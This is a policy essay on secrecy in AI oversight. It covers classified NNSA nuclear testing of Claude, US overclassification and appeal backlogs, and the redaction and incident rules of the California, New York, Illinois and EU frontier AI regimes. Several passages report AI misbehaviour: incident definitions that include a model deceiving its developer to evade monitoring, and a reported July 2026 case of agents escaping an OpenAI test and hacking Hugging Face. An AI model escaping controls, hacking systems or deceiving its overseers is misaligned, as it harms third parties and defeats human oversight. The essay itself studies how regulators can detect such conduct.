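The government tested that reading in 1979 against *The Progressive*, a small political magazine in Wisconsin. Howard Morland, a freelance writer without a security clearance, had written an article for it explaining how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland said the article drew on public sources and interviews. The government argued that it still contained Restricted Data and asked a federal court to stop publication.

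In March the judge, Robert Warren, issued a preliminary injunction. He doubted that the article was a do-it-yourself guide, but thought it might help a medium-sized country develop a hydrogen bomb faster. The magazine appealed. In September, before the appeals court ruled, a Madison newspaper published a letter by another amateur, Charles Hansen, containing much of the same information. The government dropped the case, and *The Progressive* published Morland's article in its November issue.

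So the Act was enough to silence a private author for about six months, but no higher court has decided whether the Constitution allows that. The case also showed a practical problem with declaring ideas secret from birth. If one amateur can work out a secret from public material, another probably can too, and suing the first one shows everyone that the first one was on the right track.

### Nuclear tests of AI models

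A language model can combine public sources much faster than Morland could. If a developer asks its model how to build a nuclear bomb and gets a correct answer, the answer may be Restricted Data, and staff without clearances can't tell whether it is correct. This makes it hard for a company to test its model's nuclear knowledge on its own, let alone publish the results.

Anthropic's *Nuclear safeguards for AI* describes the company's work with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department responsible for nuclear weapons. NNSA staff spent a year probing Claude models in a secure environment. The agency then wrote a list of signs that a conversation might be about weapons development, at a classification level that allowed it to share the list with Anthropic, which used it to build a filter. In a test on several hundred artificial prompts, the filter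 caught 94.8% of the harmful ones and flagged none of the harmless ones. On real traffic, it wrongly flagged some conversations about events in the Middle East.

Anthropic published those scores, but not the list or what NNSA staff got from Claude. In system cards from 2025, it said that it doesn't publish the results of NNSA's tests and that the agency gives it only high-level metrics and guidance. The government may therefore know more than Anthropic about one of Claude's abilities, which reverses the usual disclosure problem of developers knowing more than the government.

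OpenAI had published more about a less complete test. Its December 2024 system card for the o1 model gave scores on nuclear questions that used no classified information or Restricted Data. OpenAI acknowledged that this limited its ability to assess specific steps in developing a weapon. Readers can therefore see the results of a test that leaves out the most important material, but not those of the better test they know exists.

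Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, who has a background in nuclear safety, calls Anthropic's filter "security theater". AI Now Institute's *Anthropic Has a Plan* summarises the argument that the filter has nothing to protect if Claude never had access to nuclear secrets. The Morland case suggests that this conclusion doesn't follow, since neither Morland nor Hansen had access to secrets either. But outsiders can't settle the disagreement without knowing what NNSA found. More testing of this kind was already planned in 2024, when President Biden issued a memorandum directing the Energy Department and other agencies to test AI safety in classified settings, according to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024).

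### How much is overclassified

Everyone who has studied the system seems to agree that officials classify too much, but nobody knows how much. In 1997 a bipartisan commission chaired by Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan blamed an entrenched "culture of secrecy". It urged Congress to take over setting the rules and to allow classification only where there was a demonstrable need. The Knight First Amendment Institute notes that Congress largely ignored the recommendations.

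The best-known estimates of overclassification come from a House hearing in August 2004 and are personal judgements, not counts. Carol Haave, a senior Pentagon security official, thought that half of classified information shouldn't be classified. William Leonard, who ran ISOO, put the share slightly higher. The subcommittee's chairman, Christopher Shays, said some people put it at 90%, and mentioned that officials had once classified a former dictator's taste in cocktails. Government Executive's *Agencies misuse classification authority, managers say* (2004) reports these figures.

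The U.S. Congress was told at a 2016 hearing that 50 to 90% of classified material was not properly labelled. In 2023, according to *Senate Hearing 118-57*, a senator said experts believed that the government could safely publish 50 to 90% of classified material. These claims differ, because a document can deserve its marking at first and be harmless twenty years later. Since both used the same range, people seem to have been repeating an old estimate.

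A 2006 audit checked a sample of the historical records that agencies had removed from the open shelves of the National Archives. The auditors judged 24% of the removals clearly inappropriate and another 12% questionable, according to *Archive Audit Suggests Overclassification is Rampant* (2006), from the Federation of American Scientists (FAS). FAS treated the audit as a snapshot of classification across the government. The audit is weak evidence for that, because it covered old papers that the public had already been able to read, not current secrets such as war plans.

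In the Reducing Over-Classification Act of 2010, Congress required inspectors general, the internal watchdogs of federal agencies, to evaluate their agencies' classification practices by September 2013 and again by September 2016. In 2013, the Justice Department's inspector general reviewed a small sample and found no sign of widespread misclassification, but did find unclassified information marked as classified and officials who misunderstood the rules. These findings are much milder than the 2004 estimates, though a small sample from one department can't refute those estimates.

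### Challenges from inside and outside

People who are allowed to read classified information are best placed to notice when it doesn't need to be secret. Under the executive order, they are "encouraged and expected" to challenge markings they think are wrong. The order provides for an impartial review, protection from retaliation and a right of appeal to the Interagency Security Classification Appeals Panel. In fiscal year 2024 the panel received one such appeal, from someone at the National Security Agency. The panel upheld the classification but told the agency to mark more precisely which portions were secret. One appeal is very few for the whole government, although agencies may settle other challenges internally.

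Members of the public can ask an agency to review a particular classified document through a process called mandatory declassification review. They have to describe the document, as they would under FOIA. In fiscal year 2016, agencies reviewed 248,413 pages this way and released 47% in full and 37% in part, according to the National Archives. A partial release can be anything from most of a page to a few words.

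If the agency refuses, or doesn't answer within a year, the requester can go to the appeals panel. Its members are senior officials from the State, Defense and Justice departments, the National Archives, the office of the Director of National Intelligence, and the White House. The CIA can vote when its own information is at stake. This may not sound like a panel that would release much, but it has overruled agencies on most of the documents it has considered. National Archives' *Mandatory Declassification Review (MDR) Forum* (2019) gives its record from 1996 to 2019:

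| Panel's decision | Documents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Declassified in full | 998 | 32% |
| Declassified in part | 1,367 | 43% |
| Agency's classification upheld | 803 | 25% |

In fiscal year 2024 the panel released at least part of 26 of the 33 documents it considered. Unredacted's *Is ISCAP a Victim of Its Success* (2017), a blog post from the National Security Archive, a private research group, credits majority voting for the panel's releases. An agency that wants to keep a forty-year-old document secret can be outvoted by members with less at stake. In 1998, for example, the panel released in full a 1964 White House memo on the emergency use of nuclear weapons, after defence agencies had withheld its substance.

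The 75% reversal rate is good evidence that agencies hold on to old secrets for too long. Many of the documents are decades old, and the agencies had usually had a chance to review them again but either refused to release them or failed to answer in time. The rate is weak evidence about new secrets, because some of the old documents were properly classified to begin with. It also doesn't mean that 75% of all secrets are unjustified, since requesters choose cases they think they can win.

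The panel's main weakness is speed. Its backlog grew from 221 appeals in 2010 to 1,286 in 2019 and has stayed around or above 1,200 since. In fiscal year 2024 it decided 14 appeals and closed another 44 that were ineligible or withdrawn. At that rate it would need about twenty years to clear the backlog, even with no new appeals. LLRX's *Unlocking History* (2024) found that two researchers had filed 693 of the 1,195 pending appeals. Few journalists appeal, because a decision can take more than a decade, which would be far too late for a document about an AI model to matter.

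The panel's decisions have also had little effect beyond the documents it reviews. The executive order only requires agencies to "consider" them, and Unredacted found little sign that the CIA or the Pentagon had changed their habits. In August 2026, ISOO announced in *Reforming the “Court of Last Resort” for Declassification Decisions* that panel staff will look for cases that can settle many others and require agencies to confirm that they have updated their classification guides. More than half the backlog consists of appeals in which an agency missed its deadline, and the panel may also send these back to the agencies. That could force some overdue decisions, or the same offices could ignore the requests again.

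### Automatic release and the oversight office

Historically valuable records are supposed to become public automatically after 25 years, whether or not anyone has reviewed them. In practice, agencies first check them for information covered by nine exemptions, and can keep that information secret for 50 or sometimes 75 years. Agencies reviewed about 102 million pages in fiscal year 2016 under this and related programmes and declassified 43% of them. By 2023, according to U.S. Senate testimony and statements, hundreds of millions of pages were awaiting declassification.

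Age and public interest don't guarantee release either. The Public Interest Declassification Board's *Annual Report to Congress for Calendar Year 2025* (2026) criticizes the continued classification, against the 9/11 Commission's wishes, of seventeen of the Commission's interview transcripts and its summary of the intelligence briefings before the attacks. AI may help with the volume of records awaiting review. The State Department began using it to help review old diplomatic cables in 2022 and had reviewed 450,000 by June 2024.

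ISOO can demand that an agency declassify something, though the agency can appeal to the President. Its inspections are small. In fiscal year 2024 it visited five agencies and checked 161 classified documents, 34% of which contained errors. The most common error was a missing list of sources, so the 34% is not a rate of overclassification. The inspectors also found faults in eight of nine classification guides, the manuals that tell staff what to mark as secret. At one agency, four officials had the power to classify but hadn't used it in nearly 15 years. ISOO doesn't name the agency, so Congress and the public can't easily press it to improve.

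A broader review, in which the executive order required agencies to re-examine all their classification guides, had more visible results. In the first round, agencies reviewed more than 3,100 guides and cancelled or consolidated nearly a third, according to the National Archives. Cancelling an obsolete guide stops staff from applying it to new documents, though merging two guides doesn't necessarily release anything.

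The President can bypass all these procedures. In July 2026 Donald Trump said the acting intelligence director, Bill Pulte, could declassify "whatever" he wanted (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Trump says Pulte can declassify 'whatever' he wants*). A former official warned that careless releases could expose hacking tools, damage foreign relations or get people killed. Such discretion is a poor remedy for overclassification, because whoever chooses the documents can release the ones that help the President and keep the rest secret.

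### Why officials still choose secrecy

The executive order allows the same penalties, from a reprimand to dismissal, for officials who negligently leak secrets and those who negligently classify harmless information. Goitein (2023) of the Brennan Center for Justice told a Senate committee that, in practice, officials who fail to protect sensitive information face harsh penalties, while nobody has ever faced serious consequences for classifying too much.

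Overclassification persists partly because unnecessary secrets are harder to notice than leaks. The people harmed by an unnecessary secret usually don't know it exists, so they can't complain. Copying an old marking is also quicker than working out whether it still applies, and taxpayers, rather than the official who copies it, pay to store and guard the document. The whole system costs more than $18 billion a year, according to the figure from the Senate hearing.

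Lauren Harper, writing for the Knight First Amendment Institute, wants Congress to change the incentives through financial penalties for the leaders of agencies that habitually overclassify, cash awards for employees who win challenges, and a rule that agencies spend the equivalent of 10% of their classification costs on declassification. The awards would be easier to try than the penalties because they need only a successful challenge, while the penalties would need a reliable measure of overclassification, which doesn't exist. Awards might attract some frivolous claims, but that risk is worth taking when one insider appeal reaches the panel in a year.

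## California, New York and Illinois: frontier AI laws that permit redaction

The frontier AI laws in California, New York and Illinois each require developers to publish safety documents on their own websites and let them redact parts. Unlike classification, which officials decide, the first decision about what to keep secret is therefore made by the companies.

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. Its text is in AGORA, an online archive of AI laws, as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act was almost entirely replaced by amendments in March 2026 and takes effect on 1 January 2027. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (Public Act 104-0538) takes effect on the same day, but developers don't have to publish a safety framework or hire an auditor until 2028.

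The laws share most of their wording. They cover models trained with more than 10^26 operations, a measure of computing power, and put the heaviest duties on "large" developers, those with revenue above $500 million in the previous year. All three are about catastrophic risk, roughly the risk that a model will help kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. For a large developer, they sort information like this:

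| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anyone can read | Safety framework; a report on each new model with summaries of its risk assessments | The same | The same, plus a redacted audit report and a summary of its findings |
| Only the state receives | Incident reports within 15 days; summaries of internal-use risk, normally every three months | Incident reports within 72 hours; the same summaries | Incident reports within 72 hours; the same summaries |
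| No outsider need see | Redacted passages; full risk assessments | The same, unless the state's new AI office requires more | Whatever the auditor doesn't need for the audit |
| First anonymised incident report | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

Smaller frontier developers have to publish only basic facts about a new model, such as its release date, languages and intended uses. They must also report incidents, but the penalties in the table apply only to large developers.

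A large developer's framework must cover ten topics, including how it secures unreleased weights and how it decides whether to use a model extensively inside the company. California requires the framework to describe how the developer "approaches" each topic, while New York requires it to describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" each one. *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, a note by the law firm Morrison Foerster, calls the required frameworks identical. But the difference in wording could matter, because a developer that describes its approach in general terms has little to redact.

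The word "summaries" has a similar effect. A developer can leave an awkward test result out of a summary, provided the summary isn't materially misleading. Because this isn't a redaction, the developer doesn't have to tell readers that something is missing.

### The redaction rule, clause by clause

The three states use nearly the same redaction rule. A developer may make redactions "necessary" to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or US national security, or to comply with federal or state law. The rule applies when a developer "publishes documents to comply with" the section on public disclosure, so it doesn't permit redactions in incident reports to the state.

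SB 53 doesn't define trade secrets. The original RAISE Act defined them, much as most states' general laws do, as information that is valuable because others don't know it and that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret. A training method could easily meet that definition, but it would be harder to argue that an embarrassing test result does. The trade secret ground for redaction is also narrower than FOIA's Exemption 4, which covers other confidential commercial information. The Illinois legislature seems to have known the difference, because its Act lets a developer impose security rules on an auditor to protect "trade secrets and confidential business information", but of the two, only trade secrets are a ground for redaction.

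The statutory list of grounds for redaction is exhaustive, unlike the one in Anthropic's redaction policy. A company that applied a policy like Anthropic's to a document the law requires could easily redact more than the law allows.

Companies can redact information to protect cybersecurity and public safety, which addresses the worries about theft and misuse. They can also redact it to protect national security, which is a stranger reason because no official needs to have classified the information or even agreed that it is dangerous. Redaction to comply with the law would cover, for example, classified results from a federal test.

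The rule permits only redactions that are "necessary". A redaction isn't necessary if publication would do no harm, or if a shorter redaction would protect the secret just as well. Read this way, the rule is stricter than *Argus Leader*, under which confidential information is mostly whatever a company actually keeps private. No court appears to have tested this reading. EPA has to review many of chemical companies' secrecy claims, but no official in the three states has a duty to review an AI developer's redactions.

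Developers must also "describe the character and justification of the redaction" in the published version. Like a Vaughn index, this description should tell readers what kind of information is missing and why. The duty applies only "to the extent permitted by the concerns that justify redaction". Some limit is reasonable because a precise description of a security flaw could reveal the flaw, but this one also leaves room for a company to write only "removed for public safety". A dishonest description might violate the separate ban on materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, though that ban exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith.

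The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology associations objected to making companies justify their redactions. In a letter reproduced in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis of the bill, they argued that the law should instead exempt sensitive information from disclosure. Under that approach, readers could not tell that a company had left anything out.

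Finally, the developer must keep the unredacted information for five years. This helps only if somebody can get hold of it.

### Can an official demand the unredacted text?

SB 53 doesn't expressly give any official the power to demand the unredacted text. California's Office of Emergency Services, which receives the confidential reports, can't order a developer to hand over the full version of a published document. The attorney general enforces the law by suing, and could presumably get the text through a subpoena or during the lawsuit. The five-year retention rule makes most sense as a way to preserve evidence for such a case. But the attorney general would need some reason to start a case, and the best evidence that a redaction was unnecessary is the redacted text.

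An employee could supply the reason by reporting an unnecessary redaction, which is arguably a violation. SB 53 protects employees responsible for managing the risk of critical safety incidents if they report a violation to the attorney general or a federal authority. Legislators removed contractors from this protection before the bill passed. Illinois protects any employee who reports a violation in good faith. New York's Act has no whistleblower section of its own.

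California's SB 53 doesn't apply where it "strictly conflicts" with a contract between a developer and a federal agency, so a secrecy clause in such a contract might override the duty to publish.

California's earlier and much tougher bill, SB 1047, would have given the attorney general redacted records and the authority to request unredacted copies. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024, objecting mainly that it targeted models by size and cost rather than by how people used them. SB 53 could have kept the authority to request unredacted copies without conflicting with his objections.

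### What New York gave up

Under the version of New York's RAISE Act that Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, reproduced in AGORA's *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)* (2025), the public would have seen a redacted safety protocol. The attorney general and the state's homeland security division could have read the same protocol on request, with redactions only where federal law required them. Developers could therefore have redacted trade secrets from the public's copy but not from the state's, which is about as much secrecy as commercial interests justify.

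Developers would also have had to record their safety tests in enough detail for third parties to repeat them, and to keep those records for as long as the model was in use, plus five years.

The original Act was weaker in other ways. It didn't require developers to explain their redactions to the public or publish a report on each new model. It also had no public-records exemption of its own, so officials would have had to rely on New York's general exemptions, such as the one for trade secrets, to withhold an unredacted protocol.

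Hochul complained in her signing memorandum that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). That concern may explain some of the changes. The clause giving officials access was one of the more specific parts of the bill, so it was more likely removed to match California. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* gives matching California as the reason for the new oversight arrangements. The amendments also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones.

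New York could still recover some of what it lost. The final text, published by the New York State Senate, creates an office in the Department of Financial Services and lets it consider new reporting requirements, including a requirement that developers send it their frameworks. Developers may redact only the documents they publish, so the office could presumably require unredacted copies. It would first have to consider how to keep those copies confidential, because the Act's records exemption covers incident reports and internal-use assessments but not frameworks.

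### The auditor in Illinois

Of the three states, only Illinois guarantees that an outsider can see what developers redact. From 2028, every large developer must hire an independent auditor each year. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's pay can't depend on the result. An earlier version of California's SB 53 also required audits, starting in 2030, but legislators dropped the requirement shortly before passage.

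The Illinois auditor can see everything reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of published documents. The developer may require the auditor to read the material on its premises, forbid notes and copies, and impose a duty of confidentiality. NRC inspectors similarly read the nuclear industry's private evaluations at a plant.

The auditor checks compliance with the section of the Act that contains the redaction rule, so the audit should cover whether the redactions were necessary. However, the Act doesn't specifically require the audit report to discuss redactions. An auditor who found an improper redaction would probably have to report it as a "material deviation" from the developer's duties, but might not break a clear rule by never checking for them.

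The developer gets the finished report first. Within 30 days it must publish a high-level summary and a copy "with appropriate redactions", and send the redacted copy to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency. The next clause requires the developer to give those officials access to the report on request, also "with redactions", so as written the clause seems to give them nothing new.

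The Act also exempts from public records requests "any unredacted version" of the audit report that officials hold, even though they have no right to demand such copies. The exemption also covers any of the auditor's notes and working papers that reach them.

The Illinois drafters may have borrowed their arrangement from New York's original RAISE Act and later narrowed officials' access without removing the exemption that went with it. The original act had the same two steps for safety protocols. Developers would publish a copy "with appropriate redactions" and send it to officials, then give officials nearly full access on request. Illinois also uses the phrase "appropriate redactions", but without the definition New York gave it.

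The exemption could also be deliberate. Officials might get an unredacted audit through a lawsuit or from a whistleblower, or a developer might volunteer one knowing that nobody could obtain it through a records request. Under either explanation, officials have no clear right to see the full report. If an auditor concluded that a developer had falsely claimed trade secrecy to hide embarrassing results, the developer could try to redact the details of that conclusion as well. An unnecessary redaction would be illegal, but the officials who enforce the law might have only the redacted copy.

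### Incident reports that stay with the state

A critical safety incident is one of four things under all three laws:

- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their theft or alteration, that results in death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

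The list is so narrow that a developer wouldn't have to report the theft of a frontier model's weights if nobody got hurt. The original RAISE Act would have covered such a theft if it showed an increased risk of critical harm. SB 53 didn't even cover the July 2026 incident in which agents escaped an OpenAI test and hacked Hugging Face (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). The closest category, deception, requires the model to have deceived its own developer, so breaking into somebody else's computers isn't enough.

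The incident reports can also be very short. California asks for the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use. Nuclear plants have to send the NRC much fuller event reports. The NRC publishes those reports, but the three states exempt the AI reports from their public records laws.

California's exemption covers the entire report, including the date and type of incident. The legislature justified this by finding that publishing some of the information in these reports could endanger people or hamper emergency work. That is a good reason to redact such information, but not to withhold the whole report, especially once the emergency is over. Officials may share reports with the legislature, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies, but they must first "strongly consider" risks to trade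 secrets and security.

The copied laws contain some drafting errors. New York's exemption for internal-use assessments cites section 1421, but the duty to submit summaries of them is in New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026). California's matching exemption cites the right section. Illinois exempts whistleblower reports made under section 30, but that section doesn't cover whistleblowing. A court would probably apply the exemptions as intended, but someone requesting the records could try to use the errors to get them.

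The public is supposed to learn about incidents later, from annual reports containing "anonymized and aggregated" information, which are due in California from 1 January 2027. The three laws require officials to send these reports to the governor and legislators but don't mention publication, although the Assembly committee expected in its analysis that California's would be public. Because there are so few developers, officials may have to choose between descriptions that readers can trace to a company and descriptions that contain almost no information.

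### Why internal-use assessments left the public tier

Large developers must also send the state a summary, normally every three months, of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of frontier models. In California, a developer can choose another "reasonable schedule" by informing the Office of Emergency Services, while New York and Illinois require officials to agree to the change.

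These assessments were originally going to be public. In July 2025, state senator Scott Wiener, the bill's author, expanded SB 53 into what his *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure* called a first-in-the-nation transparency requirement for the largest AI companies. Amendments in September dropped the requirement to publish the internal-use assessments, required only summaries, and made the summaries confidential. They also removed the audits and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. The committee's analysis described the changes as a response to opponents' concerns, and *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reported that tech industry lobbying had weakened the bill.

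Wiener gave two reasons at a hearing on 11 September, transcribed in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2025). He said that the models were not yet available to the public, and that confidential reporting was one of the protections he had built in for companies, along with the right to redact trade secrets. A witness for Encode, a campaign group that co-sponsored the bill, said the final amendments came out of negotiations with the governor's administration and other interested parties.

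Trade secrets alone don't explain the move, because a developer could have redacted them from a public report. A stronger commercial argument is that even a heavily redacted report would reveal that an unreleased model exists. Developers can partly get around this, as Anthropic did when it published an assessment of a model it called only Model 2. The committee's own analysis also noted that the most serious risks may emerge well before release, so the public's lack of access to a model is only limited reassurance.

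The trade associations objected even to the confidential version, calling quarterly reports unnecessary and warning that criminals or foreign governments might steal them from the state. They cited the expert group that Newsom convened after his veto, but the passage they quoted distinguishes general details of risks, which developers can publish without undermining security, from specific vulnerabilities, which need more care. That distinction supports a public summary with a confidential annex at least as well as it supports keeping everything confidential.

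### The first year in California

There is no official count of redactions under SB 53, because developers publish the documents themselves and don't have to send the state a list of what they removed. Anthropic has openly redacted its risk reports, but those reports are far longer than the summaries the law requires, so it is unclear how many of the redactions must meet the statutory test.

The known complaints are about broken promises rather than redactions. A large developer that doesn't follow its own framework violates SB 53. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of doing this with its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had rated the model's hacking ability as high, and the group argued that OpenAI's framework therefore required safeguards against the model going rogue, which OpenAI didn't appear to have put in place. OpenAI replied that the group had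 misread the framework but conceded that the wording was "ambiguous", according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI also said it had tried to clarify the wording in the model's safety report.

The Midas Project could make this complaint because both documents were public. The dispute also shows how a company can benefit from vague drafting without redacting anything. The Midas Project's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* argues that companies repeatedly set aside their commitments when these conflict with releasing a model. This is a campaign group's interpretation, but readers can check it against the companies' documents.

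Complaints about internal use are harder to check. After the Hugging Face hack, Nathan Calvin of Encode told Fortune (2026) that a model OpenAI was using internally seemed to meet the framework's "critical" level for hacking, which requires safeguards before development can continue. He asked whether OpenAI disputed this. If OpenAI had assessed the risk, it should have sent a summary to the Office of Emergency Services, but no one outside government could request it.

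No court appears to have ruled on either accusation or on whether any redaction was necessary. Officials could be investigating in private, and SB 53 doesn't require them to announce that they have received a complaint or decided not to act on it.

Both politicians and the industry have pressed for changes to the law. OpenAI lobbied against SB 53 in 2025 but said in August that California should go further, although one expert told Fortune (2026) that stricter rules might also protect the company from competitors. According to Pho, Wiener called it a mistake that the law did not cover the July hack. Attorney General Rob Bonta, the only official who can sue for SB 53's civil penalties, has since joined a state senator in introducing a bill to slow AI development and manage its risks (CBS News, *California AG, state senator, introduce bill to strengthen AI guardrails*).

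## The European Union: full reports to the AI Office, summaries to the public

In the three US states, developers publish redacted documents, and officials have no clear right to the missing passages. The European Union's regulator receives almost entirely unredacted reports that are far more detailed than anything the states require, but developers have to publish summaries of them only if a vague condition is met.

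The EU's AI Act puts its strictest duties for general-purpose AI on developers of models with "systemic risk", roughly those whose advanced abilities could do serious harm across the EU. The European Commission, the EU's executive, enforces these duties through its AI Office. The Act states them in general terms, so most of the detail is in a voluntary Code of Practice from July 2025. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out what companies that sign the Code must send to the Office. Companies can use the Code to show that they comply with the Act, though following it isn't conclusive proof.

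### What the AI Office reads

| Document | What the AI Office gets | Deadline | What the public gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | The full text | Five business days after the company approves it | A summary, on a condition |
| Model report | The full text, minus anything national security laws require the company to remove | Release of the model, or up to 15 business days later if the Office accepts an interim report | A summary, on the same condition |
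| Serious incident report | An account of the incident and its causes, minus anything other EU law requires the company to remove | 2 to 15 days for the first version | Nothing |

The main document is the model report, in which the company must justify in detail why the model's risks are acceptable and say what would undermine that justification. It must give the Office every test result that matters for understanding the risks, with at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant test. The samples are random so that the company can't pick flattering ones, and the Office can ask for more.

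The company must also describe its security measures, its plans for developing the model over the next six months, and technical advances that materially change the risks, which could include a new model architecture. Developers guard such information closely, but its commercial value doesn't entitle them to withhold it from the Office.

The national security exception also covers laws outside Europe, so a US developer could presumably use it to remove the classified results of a federal test of its model for nuclear risks from its model report. Existing confidentiality agreements can also keep outside evaluators' reports out of a model report.

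The states may learn more than the EU about internal use, because the summaries they require cover models that companies use only internally. A model report is due only when a company puts a model on the EU market.

The Code's incident reporting rules are much broader than those in the state laws. A company has two days to report that its model contributed to a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for other serious harm. It must report even if it only has good reason to suspect that its model was involved. A final report, with a root cause analysis, is due within 60 days of resolving the incident. The company must also report the theft of a model's weights, even if nobody gets hurt. The July 2026 hack of Hugging Face, which fell outside California's definition, would probably count as a serious cybersecurity breach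 under the Code.

### When the public gets a summary

Signatories must publish summaries of their frameworks and model reports "if and insofar as necessary to assess and/or mitigate systemic risks". The Code doesn't specify who decides what is necessary, so the company presumably decides first. It could argue that publishing almost any particular passage is unnecessary because the Office already has the full report. It could even argue that publication is never necessary, though that reading would make the duty pointless. A company also needn't publish a summary for a model that meets the Code's test for being at least as safe as an existing reference model.

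When a company does publish, it can remove anything that would weaken its safeguards, as well as "sensitive commercial information", a wider category than trade secrets. Unlike California's rule, the publication rule doesn't require the company to mark or explain what it removed. Charnock and colleagues also point out that the Code doesn't specify what companies should make public about their internal use of models.

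By August 2026, 21 companies had signed the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta isn't on the list. Companies that don't follow the Code must comply with the law in some other way and tell the AI Office what they have done, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*.

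The Commission's page doesn't list what the signatories have published. Anthropic and OpenAI publish safety frameworks and reports on new models, but both were publishing system cards before the Code existed, and California now requires large developers to publish similar documents. It is therefore hard to tell whether any particular publication resulted from the Code.

### The Office's powers since August 2026

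The Act's duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Since then it has been able to demand information, get access to models and order recalls, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers* gives the maximum fine as 3% of global annual turnover and notes that enforcement starts a year later for models on the market before August 2025.

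Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), the Commission can demand as much access to a model it is evaluating as the developer's own employees have, including to the source code and the weights. It can also make the developer switch off logging that would reveal what the evaluators did. The regulator can therefore get access even to the weights, which normally belong in the withheld tier.

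The same regulation gives the Commission a useful way to check excessive secrecy claims. Once it has opened formal proceedings, the Commission can make a company justify each claim, supply a redacted copy and briefly describe each redaction. If the company doesn't, the Commission may treat the information as not confidential. After giving the company a week to object, it can also reject a claim or decide that an overriding interest favours disclosure. This resembles EPA's review of chemical companies' claims, but the Commission's review is optional and covers only documents it obtains for those proceedings.

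The EU also amended the AI Act in July 2026, mainly to simplify and postpone other duties. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) left the Act's confidentiality article and the Commission's powers over models unchanged. It put the AI Office in charge of most AI systems that a company builds on its own model, and it requires the Office to publish its decisions on violations, including the company's name and any penalty. The procedural rules for the models themselves contain no such publication requirement.

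### Asking the Commission for a report

Article 78 of the Act requires the Commission, and anyone else who helps apply the Act, to keep what they learn confidential. The Future of Life Institute's *Article 78* shows that the duty specifically covers trade secrets and source code, with an exception for cases such as revealing wrongdoing in the public interest. DATUREX's *Recital 167* reproduces the Act's explanation of the duty, which mentions public and national security as well as business secrets.

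An analysis on Oxford Law Blogs (2025) argues that Article 78 looks balanced but in practice favours trade secrecy over regulatory scrutiny. This seems mistaken for frontier models, because the Code and the July rules give the Commission access to nearly everything. Article 78 restricts the public's access more than the Commission's.

However, Article 78 protects only confidential information, while the states' exemptions cover entire incident reports, and a report can contain plenty that isn't confidential. Under Regulation 1049/2001, the EU's counterpart to FOIA, EU citizens and residents can request any document the Commission holds, including one that a company wrote. If only part of a document is exempt, the Commission must release the rest.

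Two of the regulation's exceptions matter most here. The Commission must refuse access if disclosure would undermine public security, and no public interest can override this. A description of how to get past a filter against biological weapons would presumably qualify. The Commission must also refuse access if disclosure would undermine a company's commercial interests, unless there is an overriding public interest in disclosure. That override could allow the release of an embarrassing test result. Another exception, with the same override, protects the Commission's investigations.

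The Commission has 15 working days to reply and can take another 15. If it refuses a request, the requester can ask it to reconsider. If that fails, the requester can complain to the European Ombudsman, who can criticise the Commission but can't force it to release anything, or sue in the EU's General Court, which can annul the refusal. In May 2025 the General Court (2025) ruled for the *New York Times*, which had asked for text messages between the Commission's president and the head of Pfizer. The court found that the Commission should have explained in more detail why it didn't have them, according to the Commission's *Statement by the Commission on the decision by the General Court*. Such a ruling makes the Commission decide again but doesn't give the requester the document.

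### The precedent of X's risk report

The closest precedent comes from the Digital Services Act, which makes the largest online platforms send the Commission a yearly risk assessment and later publish it with redactions. According to the European Ombudsman's *Decision on the European Commission’s refusal to give public access* (2026), a journalist asked the Commission in September 2023 for the first assessment by the social media platform X. The Commission refused without assessing what was in the report. It relied on a "general presumption" that releasing such a document would harm X's commercial interests and the Commission's own investigation of X.

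X published a redacted version in November 2024, on the last permitted day, and the journalist complained that key parts were missing. The Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission to review the report, including the redacted passages, and release as much as it could. The Commission declined. In May 2026, more than two and a half years after the request, Anjinho closed the case with a finding of maladministration, and the Commission still hadn't released anything.

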